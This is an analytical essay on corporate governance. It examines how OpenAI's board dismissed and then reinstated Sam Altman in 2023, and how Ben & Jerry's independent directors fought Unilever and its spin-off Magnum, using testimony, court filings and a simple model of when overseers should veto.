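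Altman rejects the directors' interpretation of these events. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that he refused to concede that they had dismissed him for lying, and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. He also disagreed with Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley, who had each testified that he lied to people or misled them. OpenAI's 2024 summary of the WilmerHale review likewise attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust and said product safety concerns had not caused it.

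Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving honesty, candor and resistance to oversight, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. She did not claim that any one incident was decisive. Whether Altman was deceitful or merely careless matters a great deal to his reputation, but less to a director who needs to know whether a safety committee has approved a model, because in either case she can't rely on what he tells her.

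### Evidence from Sutskever and Murati

The outside directors could check some of Altman's statements themselves. For example, he allegedly claimed that McCauley thought Toner should obviously leave the board, and McCauley knew what she had said. But they could not see how he dealt with his executives or compare what he told the board with what he told staff. For that information they relied on Sutskever and, mostly through him, on Murati.

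Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a record of his questioning in October 2025, he said he had not planned it because "it didn't seem feasible". He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left in quick succession. The board had the power to dismiss Altman throughout, but the one director who wanted to use it thought proposing it was pointless.

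After Sutskever described his concerns to the outside directors, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. OpenAI's lawyer later went through the memo with Sutskever and asked how he knew the claims in it were true.

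| Claim in the memo | Sutskever's source | Person he did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's previous employer had pushed him out for similar behavior | Murati, who was repeating what the OpenAI executive Brad Lightcap had told her | Lightcap |
| Altman had misreported legal advice about the safety board | Murati and her screenshots | Jason Kwon, whose advice it was |
| Altman had subtly retaliated after Murati criticized him | Screenshots from Murati | Diane Yoon, who had attended meetings between the two |
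| Brockman had left an earlier job under a cloud | Murati | Brockman |

Sutskever said that checking with these people "didn't occur to me" and that he had fully believed Murati. He had suggested in the memo that the directors speak to several others, but he did not know whether they had. He testified he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge in such matters.

The memo's unchecked claims may still be true. Murati later testified that Altman had said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", which gives the memo's main complaint sworn support from someone with direct experience. But the directors may have overestimated the strength of their evidence in 2023. Fifty-two pages of incidents look like many separate pieces of evidence, but if most came from Murati, an error or grievance of hers could affect nearly all of them.

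The outside directors could not depend on Sutskever's support either. He testified that he had not often dealt with Toner or McCauley in 2023 before he discussed Altman's management with Toner. In October 2023, Toner published an article that criticized OpenAI and, as he recalled, praised its rival Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed her departure with Altman, and at one point supported it. Within weeks, she and the other outside directors were relying on his evidence and vote.

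### Why they acted quickly and in secret

Sutskever feared a leak, so he sent the memo only to the three outside directors, in an email that disappeared after being read. He believed that if Altman learned of their discussions, Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear". The outside directors had reason to share this fear. Altman had already tried to remove D'Angelo, and with Sutskever they had only the four votes they needed. They would lose their majority if any of the four lost a seat or had second thoughts.

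Secrecy made it harder to check the evidence. If each conversation with an executive had a 10% chance of getting back to Altman (an invented figure), five conversations would raise the risk to about 41%. A board that expects to lose its power if the chief executive finds out therefore has a reason to stop investigating early, even when investigating further would lead to a better decision. It also can't warn investors or work out with managers how they will explain the decision to staff.

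OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review criticized the directors for acting on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, without giving Altman a chance to respond and without notice to the people most affected. Sutskever agreed that the process was "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience "in board matters". Fear and inexperience could both have contributed. More experienced directors with the same fear might have hired outside lawyers to examine the screenshots and help draft a public explanation before voting.

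Altman testified that the directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid, and refused to say more. He warned them that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos, and they replied that it was too late. They were also reluctant to explain themselves to staff, because a full explanation would have revealed that they had used screenshots from Murati, whom they had just made interim chief executive. Sutskever had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way".

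Both insiders then stopped supporting the decision. Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification and wanted Altman back. She later said the directors "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Sutskever signed the staff letter calling for Altman's return because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed. He owned vested shares worth about $4 billion, according to a message from Lightcap, but testified that he had not been worried about losing them.

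Neither withdrew the accusations, and both repeated their criticisms of Altman under oath. But an executive can think her chief executive dishonest and still believe the company would be worse off without him, especially once she sees colleagues preparing to leave. The directors may have assumed that people who complained about Altman would also stand by his dismissal.

An overseer who doubts the chief executive has to get information from somebody else, and that person can affect both p and s in the earlier inequality. Sutskever's memo raised p by making the directors more confident that the problem was real, but he then changed his mind, which lowered s, the chance that their decision would hold. Suppose a veto has a 90% chance of holding if the main insider stands by it and a 30% chance if he does not, and that the two are equally likely. Then s is 0.6. With the other values from the original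 example, the left side of the inequality is 18 and the right side is 22, so the directors should not act. If they assume he will stand by the veto, they set s at 0.9, which raises the left side to 27, and they go ahead.

The outside directors kept their formal power after Sutskever changed sides. With Altman and Brockman off the board, they held three of the four remaining seats. But they had lost the support of the only director who worked at OpenAI and could tell its employees from his own experience why the board had acted.

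## How OpenAI's board came to reverse its dismissal of Sam Altman

The board dismissed Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023, and by the following Tuesday had agreed to take him back. No court or regulator ordered the reversal, and investors could not vote to replace the directors. Even after Sutskever changed sides, the three outside directors could have kept refusing, but over those five days the consequences of refusing came to look much worse.

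### From the dismissal to the staff letter

Fried and Reiter reconstructed the events from press reports. At noon on Friday, the directors told Altman in a video call, without Brockman, that he was losing his job and his board seat. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he then quit the company. Microsoft held 49% of the for-profit subsidiary but had only a few minutes' notice. It publicly said it remained committed to OpenAI and to Murati, the interim chief executive, but privately pressed the board to bring Altman back, as did other investors led by Thrive Capital.

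OpenAI's senior managers wanted a fuller explanation than the directors would give, and they joined Altman in negotiating for his return. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, accused the directors of breaching their fiduciary duties, the legal duties they owed the organization. He told them it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One director answered that "the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission".

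This answer was legally reasonable, since OpenAI's charitable purpose was safe AI that benefits humanity, and closing a dangerous business might serve that purpose. But it was alarming to employees, who repeated it as a complaint in their letter to the board, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). They also wrote that the executives had asked the directors to resign in favor of a "qualified board".

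Altman went back to OpenAI's headquarters on Sunday, but weekend talks on his return failed. That night the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. The four remaining directors, who still included Sutskever, told staff in a memo that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded by announcing that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft, "together with colleagues".

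The staff letter began to circulate on Monday, and its signatories threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Sutskever, whom colleagues had pressed all weekend to change his mind, apologized on social media and signed the letter. The outside directors still did not give in. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), a reprint of a Financial Times report, cites a person with direct knowledge of the negotiations as saying that the board was willing to find out whether staff would really quit.

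The board also faced growing pressure from customers and investors. Some customers approached OpenAI's rivals Anthropic and Cohere in case OpenAI fell apart. Investors explored legal action to force the board to reverse its decision. Their case was probably weak, because the directors had no duty to earn them a return, but even a weak lawsuit can be expensive and unpleasant for the defendants.

Late on Monday, an OpenAI executive told staff that "intense discussions" were continuing. The directors gave in the next day, and OpenAI announced Altman's return on Wednesday, November 22.

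### How many people signed

News reports give different signature counts for the letter, mostly because they describe different hours of the same day. Tech Monitor (2023) reported an early count of 505. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reported more than 700 by Monday afternoon, and *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* reported 738 by 5:10 p.m. Eastern time.

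By the best figure, 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, signed the letter. The Irish Times attributes this figure to people with direct knowledge and gives it as the total at the end of Monday. Fried and Reiter give an earlier, rounder number, 700. All these counts are open to some doubt because the Associated Press, which had a copy of the letter, could not confirm that every signature came from an employee.

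### How the threat of mass exit worked

An employee who is alone in threatening to quit over a dismissal risks their job and has little influence. Suppose a board could dismiss no more than ten critics. If only ten people sign a letter, all of them may lose their jobs. If 500 sign, the risk to each is 2%. The risk at OpenAI was probably even lower, because some of the managers who would have had to punish the signatories were also threatening to quit. The Christian Science Monitor's *Microsoft hired the ex CEO of OpenAI* names Murati, Sutskever and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, among those ready to leave.

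As the list of signatures grew, staying off it became the riskier choice. By Monday night only 23 employees had not signed, and anyone who expected Altman to return had a reason not to be one of them. The count doesn't show how many people signed for this reason, but the last few hundred signatures are weaker evidence of what staff believed than the first few hundred.

Signing a letter is much easier than leaving a job, so the directors also had to judge how many employees would leave. Suppose a job at OpenAI is worth 100 to an employee if the company survives and nothing if it collapses, and her best alternative is worth 40. She gains by leaving only if she thinks the chance of collapse is above 60%. A new offer worth 80 would lower that threshold to 20%.

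Microsoft offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*, calls this a blanket job guarantee and argues that the threatened loss of talent ended the dispute. OpenAI's researchers would have found work without it. Marc Benioff, who ran the software company Salesforce, offered to match their pay, and Mustafa Suleyman invited them to join his startup, Inflection. But those offers would have scattered them, while at Microsoft they could stay together and work for Altman and Brockman, keeping most of what they valued about OpenAI.

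The chance of a collapse also depended on what staff expected of one another, because each had good reason to stay or leave if she thought her colleagues would do the same. The letter showed everyone how many others were threatening to leave. Fear of a collapse could then help cause one, even if nothing else at the company had changed.

Microsoft's offer also undercut the argument that destroying the company could serve the mission. That argument works only if the dangerous research stops. If nearly all of OpenAI's staff moved to Microsoft, they could continue it without any say from the nonprofit's directors. The offer therefore not only lowered s and raised C in the earlier inequality but also reduced H, the harm that a successful veto would avoid. If H falls from 100 to 40 in the original example and nothing else changes, the left side falls from 30 to 12, below the 22 on the right.

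Microsoft could press the board hard because it stood to benefit whether Altman returned to OpenAI or came to work at Microsoft, and Nadella said that he would back Altman in either case. Meanwhile, the directors' prospects without an agreement were quickly getting worse.

### What staff stood to lose, and why some signed

Many employees also had money at stake. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes a deal in which they could sell shares to Thrive Capital at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. After Altman's dismissal, outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considering valuing those shares at zero. Thrive led the investors' campaign to reinstate him, so employees who hoped to sell to Thrive had a reason to want him back too. The sale closed in February 2024, three months after he returned.

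At least one of the staff who signed the letter demanding that directors resign gave a reason other than greed or loyalty. Rosie Campbell, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, testified in 2026 that she had supported Altman's return because it seemed the best way for the company "to not disintegrate", as Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court* reports. She feared that OpenAI might otherwise collapse into Microsoft. According to The Mendocino Voice, she was then concerned that the new directors had less experience of safety than the ones they replaced.

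Sutskever gave much the same reason for signing. Murati also signed, despite her own complaints about Altman's honesty. These are only three of the 747 people who signed, and Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness two and a half years after the events. Their testimony can't show how many colleagues felt as they did. But it does show that a person could think badly of Altman, or well of the directors, and still sign, so the letter was not a vote of confidence in him.

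Employees who signed the letter to prevent OpenAI from collapsing made a collapse look more likely if the directors held out, because each signature strengthened the threat to leave. Signing had this effect even if the employee didn't want anyone to leave.

Nobody knows how many of the signatories would have left. If each had a 30% chance of leaving, OpenAI would have lost about 224 people, or 29% of its staff. A company might survive that, depending on who left. But the directors could learn the number only by letting people leave, and reversing the dismissal after that might not have brought them back.

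### Employees and suppliers as "superstakeholders"

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* offers a more general explanation of why the board was so exposed. It starts from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who use "amoral drift" to mean the tendency of listed companies to abandon social commitments under market pressure. For example, a bidder might offer to buy a clean company and raise its profits by letting it pollute. Many shareholders may dislike pollution but sell anyway, because each owns too few shares to decide the outcome and so feels little responsibility for it. Directors who foresee this may choose the dirtier strategy themselves to keep control.

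OpenAI had strong protection against pressure from investors. They could not elect its directors and had agreed to a cap on their profits, and OpenAI advised them on its website to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". But startups rarely have enough cash to pay the salaries that scarce experts can demand, so they pay partly in shares. OpenAI gave shares to its employees and to Microsoft, which supplied its computing power.

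The chapter calls such people and companies "superstakeholders". They share in future profits, as investors do, but also provide something the company can't replace. An unhappy investor can complain, sue or sell, but staff could stop working and Microsoft could withhold the computers. Altman had said earlier in 2023 that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. The founders had protected the board from shareholders, but had given a similar interest in profits to others with far more power over it.

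Shares may also change what employees want. An employee who earns only a salary has reason to prefer a stable employer, because she gains little if a risky plan succeeds and may lose her job if it fails. An employee with valuable shares can gain a great deal if the plan succeeds, so she has more reason to oppose a board that would give up profit for safety.

The chapter presents its account of the OpenAI crisis as speculation, and the letter is a poor test of it. Staff who wanted to protect their shares, staff who admired Altman and staff who feared a collapse all had reason to sign. Because 97% of employees signed, too few refused to show which motive mattered most. If more had refused, comparing employees who held many shares with those who held few might have helped.

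If the theory is right, giving directors more legal protection won't solve the problem. The chapter considers tying the size of employees' share grants to the company's safety record. That would require measuring safety, and shares received after three years can't reflect harm that appears after ten. A company could instead borrow from lenders who care about its mission and pay staff in cash, but there may be too few such lenders to finance advanced AI.

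### What the outside directors obtained

The board did not concede everything in the settlement. Mobile World Live's *OpenAI staff threaten mass exodus* lists the letter's demands, for comparison with the final terms.

| Subject | What staff demanded | What the two sides agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Altman and Brockman | Return to their jobs | Both returned, without board seats |
| Existing directors | All resign | Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left; D'Angelo stayed |
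| New directors | Bret Taylor and Will Hurd | Taylor and Lawrence Summers |

Taylor was a former chairman of Twitter, Hurd a former congressman, and Summers an economist and former Treasury secretary. The new board also promised an investigation and gave Microsoft a nonvoting observer seat, which Microsoft later gave up because of concerns about competition law.

At the time, Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* argued that the new board and the investigation could still threaten Altman's position. He had no vote on the board he now answered to, and one of its three members had helped to dismiss him.

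The directors might have been able to impose similar terms without dismissing Altman. With four votes, they could have tried to remove him from the board, keep him as chief executive and hire outside lawyers to investigate. This milder sanction would have given staff less reason to fear for the company, but it would also have left Altman in charge of the people whose evidence the investigators needed. The directors had feared that situation, perhaps rightly, but eventually had to accept it.

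Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, less than four months after his return, and three more outside directors joined at the same time. D'Angelo was the only one of the six outside directors who had served before the crisis. The other five count as co-opted under the measure that Coles and colleagues use, because they joined after Altman first became chief executive, but the measure does not show whether he chose them.

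### The WilmerHale review

A special committee of the new board hired WilmerHale on December 8, 2023. The firm's lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings but not the report itself. The committee recommended that the board endorse the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman, and the board expressed full confidence in both men.

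Much of the summary is unfavorable to the former directors, but some of it supports them. WilmerHale found that their public statement of November 17 had accurately given their decision and reasons, and that they had expected the dismissal to ease problems in OpenAI's management. Taylor told reporters that the review had concluded the board "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). The published summary does not contain those words.

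The finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" means that the board could properly have kept him, but it may still have had good reason to dismiss him. The summary contains no finding that the directors used their discretion badly in choosing to dismiss him, as distinct from how they went about it.

The summary's denial that product safety concerns led to the dismissal is compatible with the later testimony about safety reviews. The directors could doubt what Altman told them about a review without believing that the model was dangerous. The summary does not describe what he had done to lose their trust, so readers could not judge whether the directors had overreacted. Toner and McCauley hinted at their own answer in a joint statement quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024). They said they had told the investigators that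 "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

The board that received the report also had a strong interest in its conclusion, because Altman was already back at work and a finding that he should go could have restarted the crisis. The organization under review decided what the public would see, which is a reason to want the full report, though none of this is evidence that WilmerHale softened its conclusions.

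### Could a dismissal have held?

One explanation for the reversal is that the directors said too little. In their letter, staff objected to the process and to the directors' competence, and the directors had given them almost no evidence with which to judge the decision itself. According to The Mendocino Voice, McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". This is second-hand, but such a vivid accusation could easily have been more persuasive than a board statement with no examples. A fuller explanation might have stopped some employees from signing the letter, but it would have done less to reassure investors, who stood to lose money whatever Altman had done.

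Better preparation might have helped more. The directors had no permanent successor ready, and Murati, their interim chief executive, soon wanted Altman back. Microsoft made its offer two days into the crisis, after the talks had failed and while the company still lacked settled leadership. If staff had come to work on Monday under a chief executive they knew, with a clear account of what would happen to their jobs and shares, fewer would have had reason to fear a collapse. Warning Microsoft in advance would have been riskier, since it might have warned Altman or begun its own campaign sooner. But the directors could have drafted an explanation and secured Murati's support without telling Microsoft.

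The weakness of the case against Altman explains the staff letter less convincingly, because hardly anyone who signed it had seen the case. It may have mattered indirectly by making the directors less willing to explain the dismissal, since they had relied heavily on one executive's screenshots and had reason to hesitate before publishing them. Altman was still chief executive in 2026 when Toner, McCauley, Murati and Sutskever all criticized his honesty in sworn testimony, but the same evidence might have made a difference in 2023, when he had just lost his job and the board had not yet changed.

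The superstakeholder theory suggests that no dismissal could have held, because staff and Microsoft would always have had the power to reverse it. They did have that power, and good preparation would not have removed it, but they also needed a reason to use it together. Campbell and Sutskever said they acted to prevent a collapse, which the directors' handling of the dismissal had made seem likely. The evidence best fits the view that OpenAI's dependence on its staff and Microsoft made a reversal possible, and that the directors' secrecy and lack of a plan made it much more likely. With only one case, nobody can say how much each contributed.

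Suppose that a board's dismissal has a 50% chance of holding if it is well prepared and a 10% chance if it is badly prepared. With the other values from the original example, directors who prepare well should act if they are more than 44% sure that the danger is real, while those who prepare badly should not act even if they are certain.

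## Ben & Jerry's independent directors and the personal cost of opposing an owner

OpenAI's directors gave in after five days. At the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, the other company where investors could not remove such directors, the dispute became public in July 2021 and was still in court in October 2026. The directors there defied the owner, sued it twice and then lost their seats. Their case is good evidence of what overseers can lose by speaking up, though it does little to explain why others stay silent.

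Fried and Reiter give the fullest account of the Ben & Jerry's case. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes their paper discusses.

### What Unilever agreed to in 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and made it known for progressive politics. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half of their peak value, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company. To win the deal, Unilever accepted an unusual 11-seat board. It filled two seats, and the other nine went to independent directors, called Class I directors, who chose their own successors. *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026), a court filing by Ben & Jerry's Foundation on the directors' side, quotes the clause that protected them, under which Unilever "shall not" remove a Class I director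 unless a majority of the independent directors requests it in writing.

The board was primarily responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing or otherwise using the trademark if a majority reasonably found that doing so would damage the brand. It also directed the company's charitable giving, including about $5 million a year to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation by 2025.

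Unilever kept every power that the agreements did not give to the board, including control of finance and operations. It also appointed the chief executive, who was in charge of all the staff. The directors could refuse a proposal, but they had no employees of their own to carry out a decision or even post a statement on the company's website.

For 20 years the board and Unilever settled their differences in private. By the board's account, the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008. The directors objected that this would devastate the local economy and so conflict with the mission, and Unilever kept the factory open. That episode would not appear in a count of formal vetoes, although the board's power seems to have changed the outcome. Relations were often tense, and at times the directors considered suing.

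### The Israeli license

Israeli businessman Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream under license since the late 1980s, in Israel and in the territories it has controlled since 1967. Campaigners began pressing the board in about 2014 to end sales in the territories, and in July 2020 the directors told management to plan for doing so. Israeli law made a partial withdrawal difficult because it bars companies that sell in Israel from refusing customers based on where they live.

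In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced its board's decision not to renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive added a sentence saying that the company would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. Because the directors could not control the company's announcement, they had to tell NBC News that it did not reflect their position.

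At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of Unilever shares. Zinger sued, and so did investors. Nelson Peltz, an activist investor who was buying Unilever shares, advised the company's chief executive to end the boycott. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion and that the chief executive later announced his retirement. The boycott's role in either is unclear. Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time, and the headline of the article they cite for the fall attributes it to commodity prices. The headline they cite for the retirement mentions a "GSK debacle" and Peltz's arrival.

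In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by permanently transferring to him the rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. Until then he had needed Ben & Jerry's consent to renew his license. Fortune (2022) reported that the board voted 5–2 on July 1 to sue Unilever, with both of Unilever's appointees voting against. Unilever replied that it had the right to make the arrangement and that the deal had already closed.

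The directors' veto over licenses applied to the chief executive, but Unilever had acted as the owner. The directors still had an argument, because the merger agreement also barred Unilever from preventing the board from doing its job. The parties settled in December 2022 before any court decided the point, and Zinger kept the business. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. It also agreed to buy ingredients from Palestinian almond farmers, and later set the amount at $2 million a year for at least ten years.

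### Pressure on the directors and their removal

During the first lawsuit, the directors alleged that Unilever had refused to pay them and had threatened to limit the board's authority if they continued. They sued again in November 2024, claiming that Unilever had blocked donations and public statements and had threatened to dismantle the board and sue its members individually. Unilever denied the claims. An arbitrator had already ruled in its favor on one of them in March 2024, finding that it acted reasonably in rejecting the groups Mittal chose for the first donation.

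In 2025 the conflict spread to people and organizations around the board. Ben & Jerry's chief executive left. The directors said Unilever had ousted him for supporting their activism, but Unilever said he had resigned voluntarily. In June Unilever stopped funding the Foundation and accused its trustees, who included Mittal, of resisting basic oversight.

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new owner changed the bylaws rather than dismissing any Class I director. It introduced a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which disqualified Mittal and two others, and required directors to sign its code of conduct. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. By late January 2026 only two of the eight board members remained, both linked to the parent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors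 Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). Magnum reportedly planned to appoint a new independent chair, who would then choose the other independent directors. They would have the old board's formal powers but would owe their seats indirectly to the owner they oversee.

Magnum describes the changes as ordinary good governance and "wholly aligned with the merger agreement", according to Marrow's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. Term limits are common, and nine years is not a short term, but these limits applied retroactively and took effect while the affected directors were suing the owner. Protection against removal means little if the owner can rewrite the qualifications for serving.

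The former directors asked the court to rule on the bylaws, and in March 2026 the Foundation joined the case. On August 21 Judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed most of the claims. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that he found the merger agreement's "plain meaning" gave neither the Class I directors nor the Foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. Disputes over payments and board governance can continue, with Magnum as the main defendant, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026).

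The 2000 agreement gave the directors rights against the owner but, as Castel reads it, no general power to enforce them in the company's name. If only the company can sue, and the owner appoints its chief executive and has emptied its board, there may be nobody with both a reason to sue and the power to do so.

On September 4, Magnum filed counterclaims against Mittal personally, accusing her of breaching her duties to Ben & Jerry's and to Magnum. The company alleges that she was abusive, appointed friends to the board instead of independent candidates, and channeled about $350,000 from the Foundation to the Oakland Institute, a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyers called this a campaign of intimidation and said Unilever executives had earlier denounced the same allegations as slander, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). No court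 has ruled on the allegations.

In March Mittal had sued both companies for defamation. She says Unilever told her that if she did not leave voluntarily, it would announce that she was leaving because of financial misconduct (Bloomberg Law, *Former Ben & Jerry’s Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation*, 2026). Magnum calls her claims unfounded. On October 28, 2026, the judge in California said he was unlikely to dismiss the claims and was inclined to move the case to New York (Eslinger, *Unilever May Get Suit By Ex-Ben & Jerry's Chair Moved To NY*, 2026).

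### Why directors rarely pay damages

Directors and their lawyers often talk as if the personal cost of a veto, k in the earlier inequality, meant damages. A director owes the company a duty of care, which requires her to inform herself and pay attention, and a duty of loyalty, which requires her to put the company's interests before her own. It is easy to accuse directors of breaching these duties, as one of OpenAI's executives did in November 2023, but much harder to make them pay damages, because American law gives them several layers of protection.

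The first is the business judgment rule, described earlier, which protects careful decisions by directors without a conflict of interest. Many company charters also contain an exculpation clause, which removes directors' liability for damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. OpenAI's charter has a further clause shielding directors who consider only the mission in safety decisions. If someone sues anyway, the company normally pays the director's legal bills and often any settlement, which lawyers call indemnification. Directors' insurance covers much of what the company cannot afford or is not legally allowed to pay.

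For *Outside Director Liability* (2006), Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner searched for cases since 1980 in which outside directors of American public companies had paid from their own pockets. They found 13 in about 25 years, including the settlements after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Such payments generally required an unlikely combination of an insolvent company, too little insurance and a strong case against the directors. The paper concludes that the main threat to a director who performs badly is lost time, aggravation and damage to her reputation.

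Their count stops in the mid-2000s and may miss confidential payments. It also mostly covers shareholders who accused directors of supervising too little, whereas Magnum accuses Mittal of abusing her position. Several of the usual protections are weaker in a case like hers. An exculpation clause does not protect a director against a charge of disloyalty, such as steering money to her own nonprofit. Delaware law lets a company pay a director's legal expenses when the company itself sues her, but not the damages, and insurance policies often exclude claims by a company against its own directors. An owner that controls the company may also control whether it pays her lawyers promptly. The count therefore probably understates the risk of damages for a director who fights an owner, although the risk is still small for most directors.

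### The losses that insurance does not cover

| Possible loss | What happened or allegedly happened at Ben & Jerry's | Usual protection |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | Magnum's counterclaims against Mittal, undecided | Business judgment rule, exculpation, insurance |
| Legal costs | Years of litigation and alleged threats to sue members individually | Indemnification, insurance |
| Pay | Alleged refusal to pay the Class I directors in 2022 | A claim for the unpaid fees |
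| Seat | Six of eight members gone by January 2026 | A clause against removal, which bylaw changes got around |
| Reputation | Public accusations of misconduct and abuse | A defamation suit, which may take years |

The law protects directors best against having to pay damages, which is the loss they are least likely to suffer. Suppose a director earns $50,000 a year, has four years left to serve, and thinks she has a 50% chance of losing her seat if she opposes the owner. Her expected loss of pay is $100,000. A one in 1,000 chance of also having to pay $1 million in damages would add only $1,000. In this hypothetical case, the risk of damages would have to be 100 times higher to match the expected loss of pay.

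Lost pay may matter less to a director than harm to her health and reputation. Mittal says she suffered depression, insomnia and damage to her reputation, according to HNGN's *Unilever Faces Defamation Claims From Former Ben & Jerry's Board Chair* (2026). No insurer can reimburse these harms, and even a director who wins a defamation case may have lost other appointments by then. True accusations can also deter directors. Once a director becomes an opponent, an owner has more reason to look for real weaknesses in her record, such as a grant to an organization she runs.

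Going along with management also carries risks. The best-known cases of directors paying personally are Enron and WorldCom, where they paid because they had failed to stop what executives were doing. But a passive director suffers only if the plan goes wrong, someone proves what the board knew, and the claim gets past her protections against liability. That may take years, and she shares the blame with everyone else who voted yes. A director who objects is easy for management to identify and can lose her seat within months.

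The imbalance is larger when the people at risk are outsiders. Defrauded shareholders can sue the directors, but people harmed by a public benefit corporation cannot sue over its neglect of its stated benefit. A director who approves an unsafe product may therefore face less personal risk than one who approves false accounts.

None of this stopped the Ben & Jerry's directors. A self-perpetuating board can select people who care more about the cause than about keeping their seats, and an activist may lose more respect among her colleagues by backing down than by being defeated. For such a director, k could be close to zero or even negative. Someone with a career on corporate boards would see the same events differently, and so might anyone Magnum's new chair invites to join. The case shows that personal costs can be severe, but not how many directors elsewhere have kept quiet to avoid them.

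### Do mission guardians do too little or too much?

Critics of self-appointed guardians usually expect them to do too little. A company can't reward directors for achieving a mission as open-ended as benefiting society, while investors, founders, business partners and employees with shares all press for profit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests that a drift towards profit may be inevitable.

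Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen, but argue that the same lack of accountability can lead guardians to do too much. No one with money at stake can dismiss them, and they gain nothing by choosing an effective method over a symbolic one. They can therefore harm investors and defeat their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". At Ben & Jerry's, directors who wanted to stop ice cream sales in the occupied territories ended up with a seller there who no longer needed their permission. At OpenAI, most of the directors who doubted Altman's candor lost their seats, and Murati and Sutskever eventually left to found competitors.

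A failed veto can make things worse, and the inequality for deciding when to veto left out that possibility. With the original values and an 80% chance that the veto holds, the left side is 24 and the right side is 22, so the overseer vetoes. If failure would do additional harm of 20, the 20% chance of failure adds 4 to the right side, raising it to 26, and she should look for a milder measure.

The evidence that the directors' opposition backfired is weaker than it first appears. If they had done nothing, Zinger would probably have kept selling the ice cream under license. Their defeat was still a real loss, because it made his position permanent. They also won promises worth at least $25 million for causes they supported, though they now say that Unilever has broken some of those promises. Similarly, nobody knows whether OpenAI would be safer today if its directors had not fired Altman.

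Fried and Reiter also argue that the boycott fell outside the directors' job. The historical mission concerned matters like sustainable farming and philanthropy, and the company's articles described it as "nonpartisan". But the same passage of the articles also included eliminating injustices in "local, national and international communities", and the agreement allowed the mission's objectives to evolve. The directors and Unilever therefore both had plausible readings of the mission. This ambiguity gives an overseer little help in a dispute, because the owner can always say that she has exceeded her authority.

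Another explanation is that the directors had too little power to finish what they started. Unilever could sell the Israeli business without their consent, and it controlled the website and payroll. *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025), written before the directors lost their seats, found that the board's independent majority had proved "surprisingly resilient" and had protected the mission far better than contractual promises had. Magnum removed that majority within months, which counts against the paper's conclusion but doesn't show that directors with stronger rights would have failed too. OpenAI's directors had full control of the company and still lost, though to staff and a supplier they could not command.

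Two crises are also too few to show how often guardians go too far. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies with this arrangement, and they acknowledge that it worked well enough at Ben & Jerry's for two decades. During that time, the board apparently won at least one dispute without harming anyone's investment.

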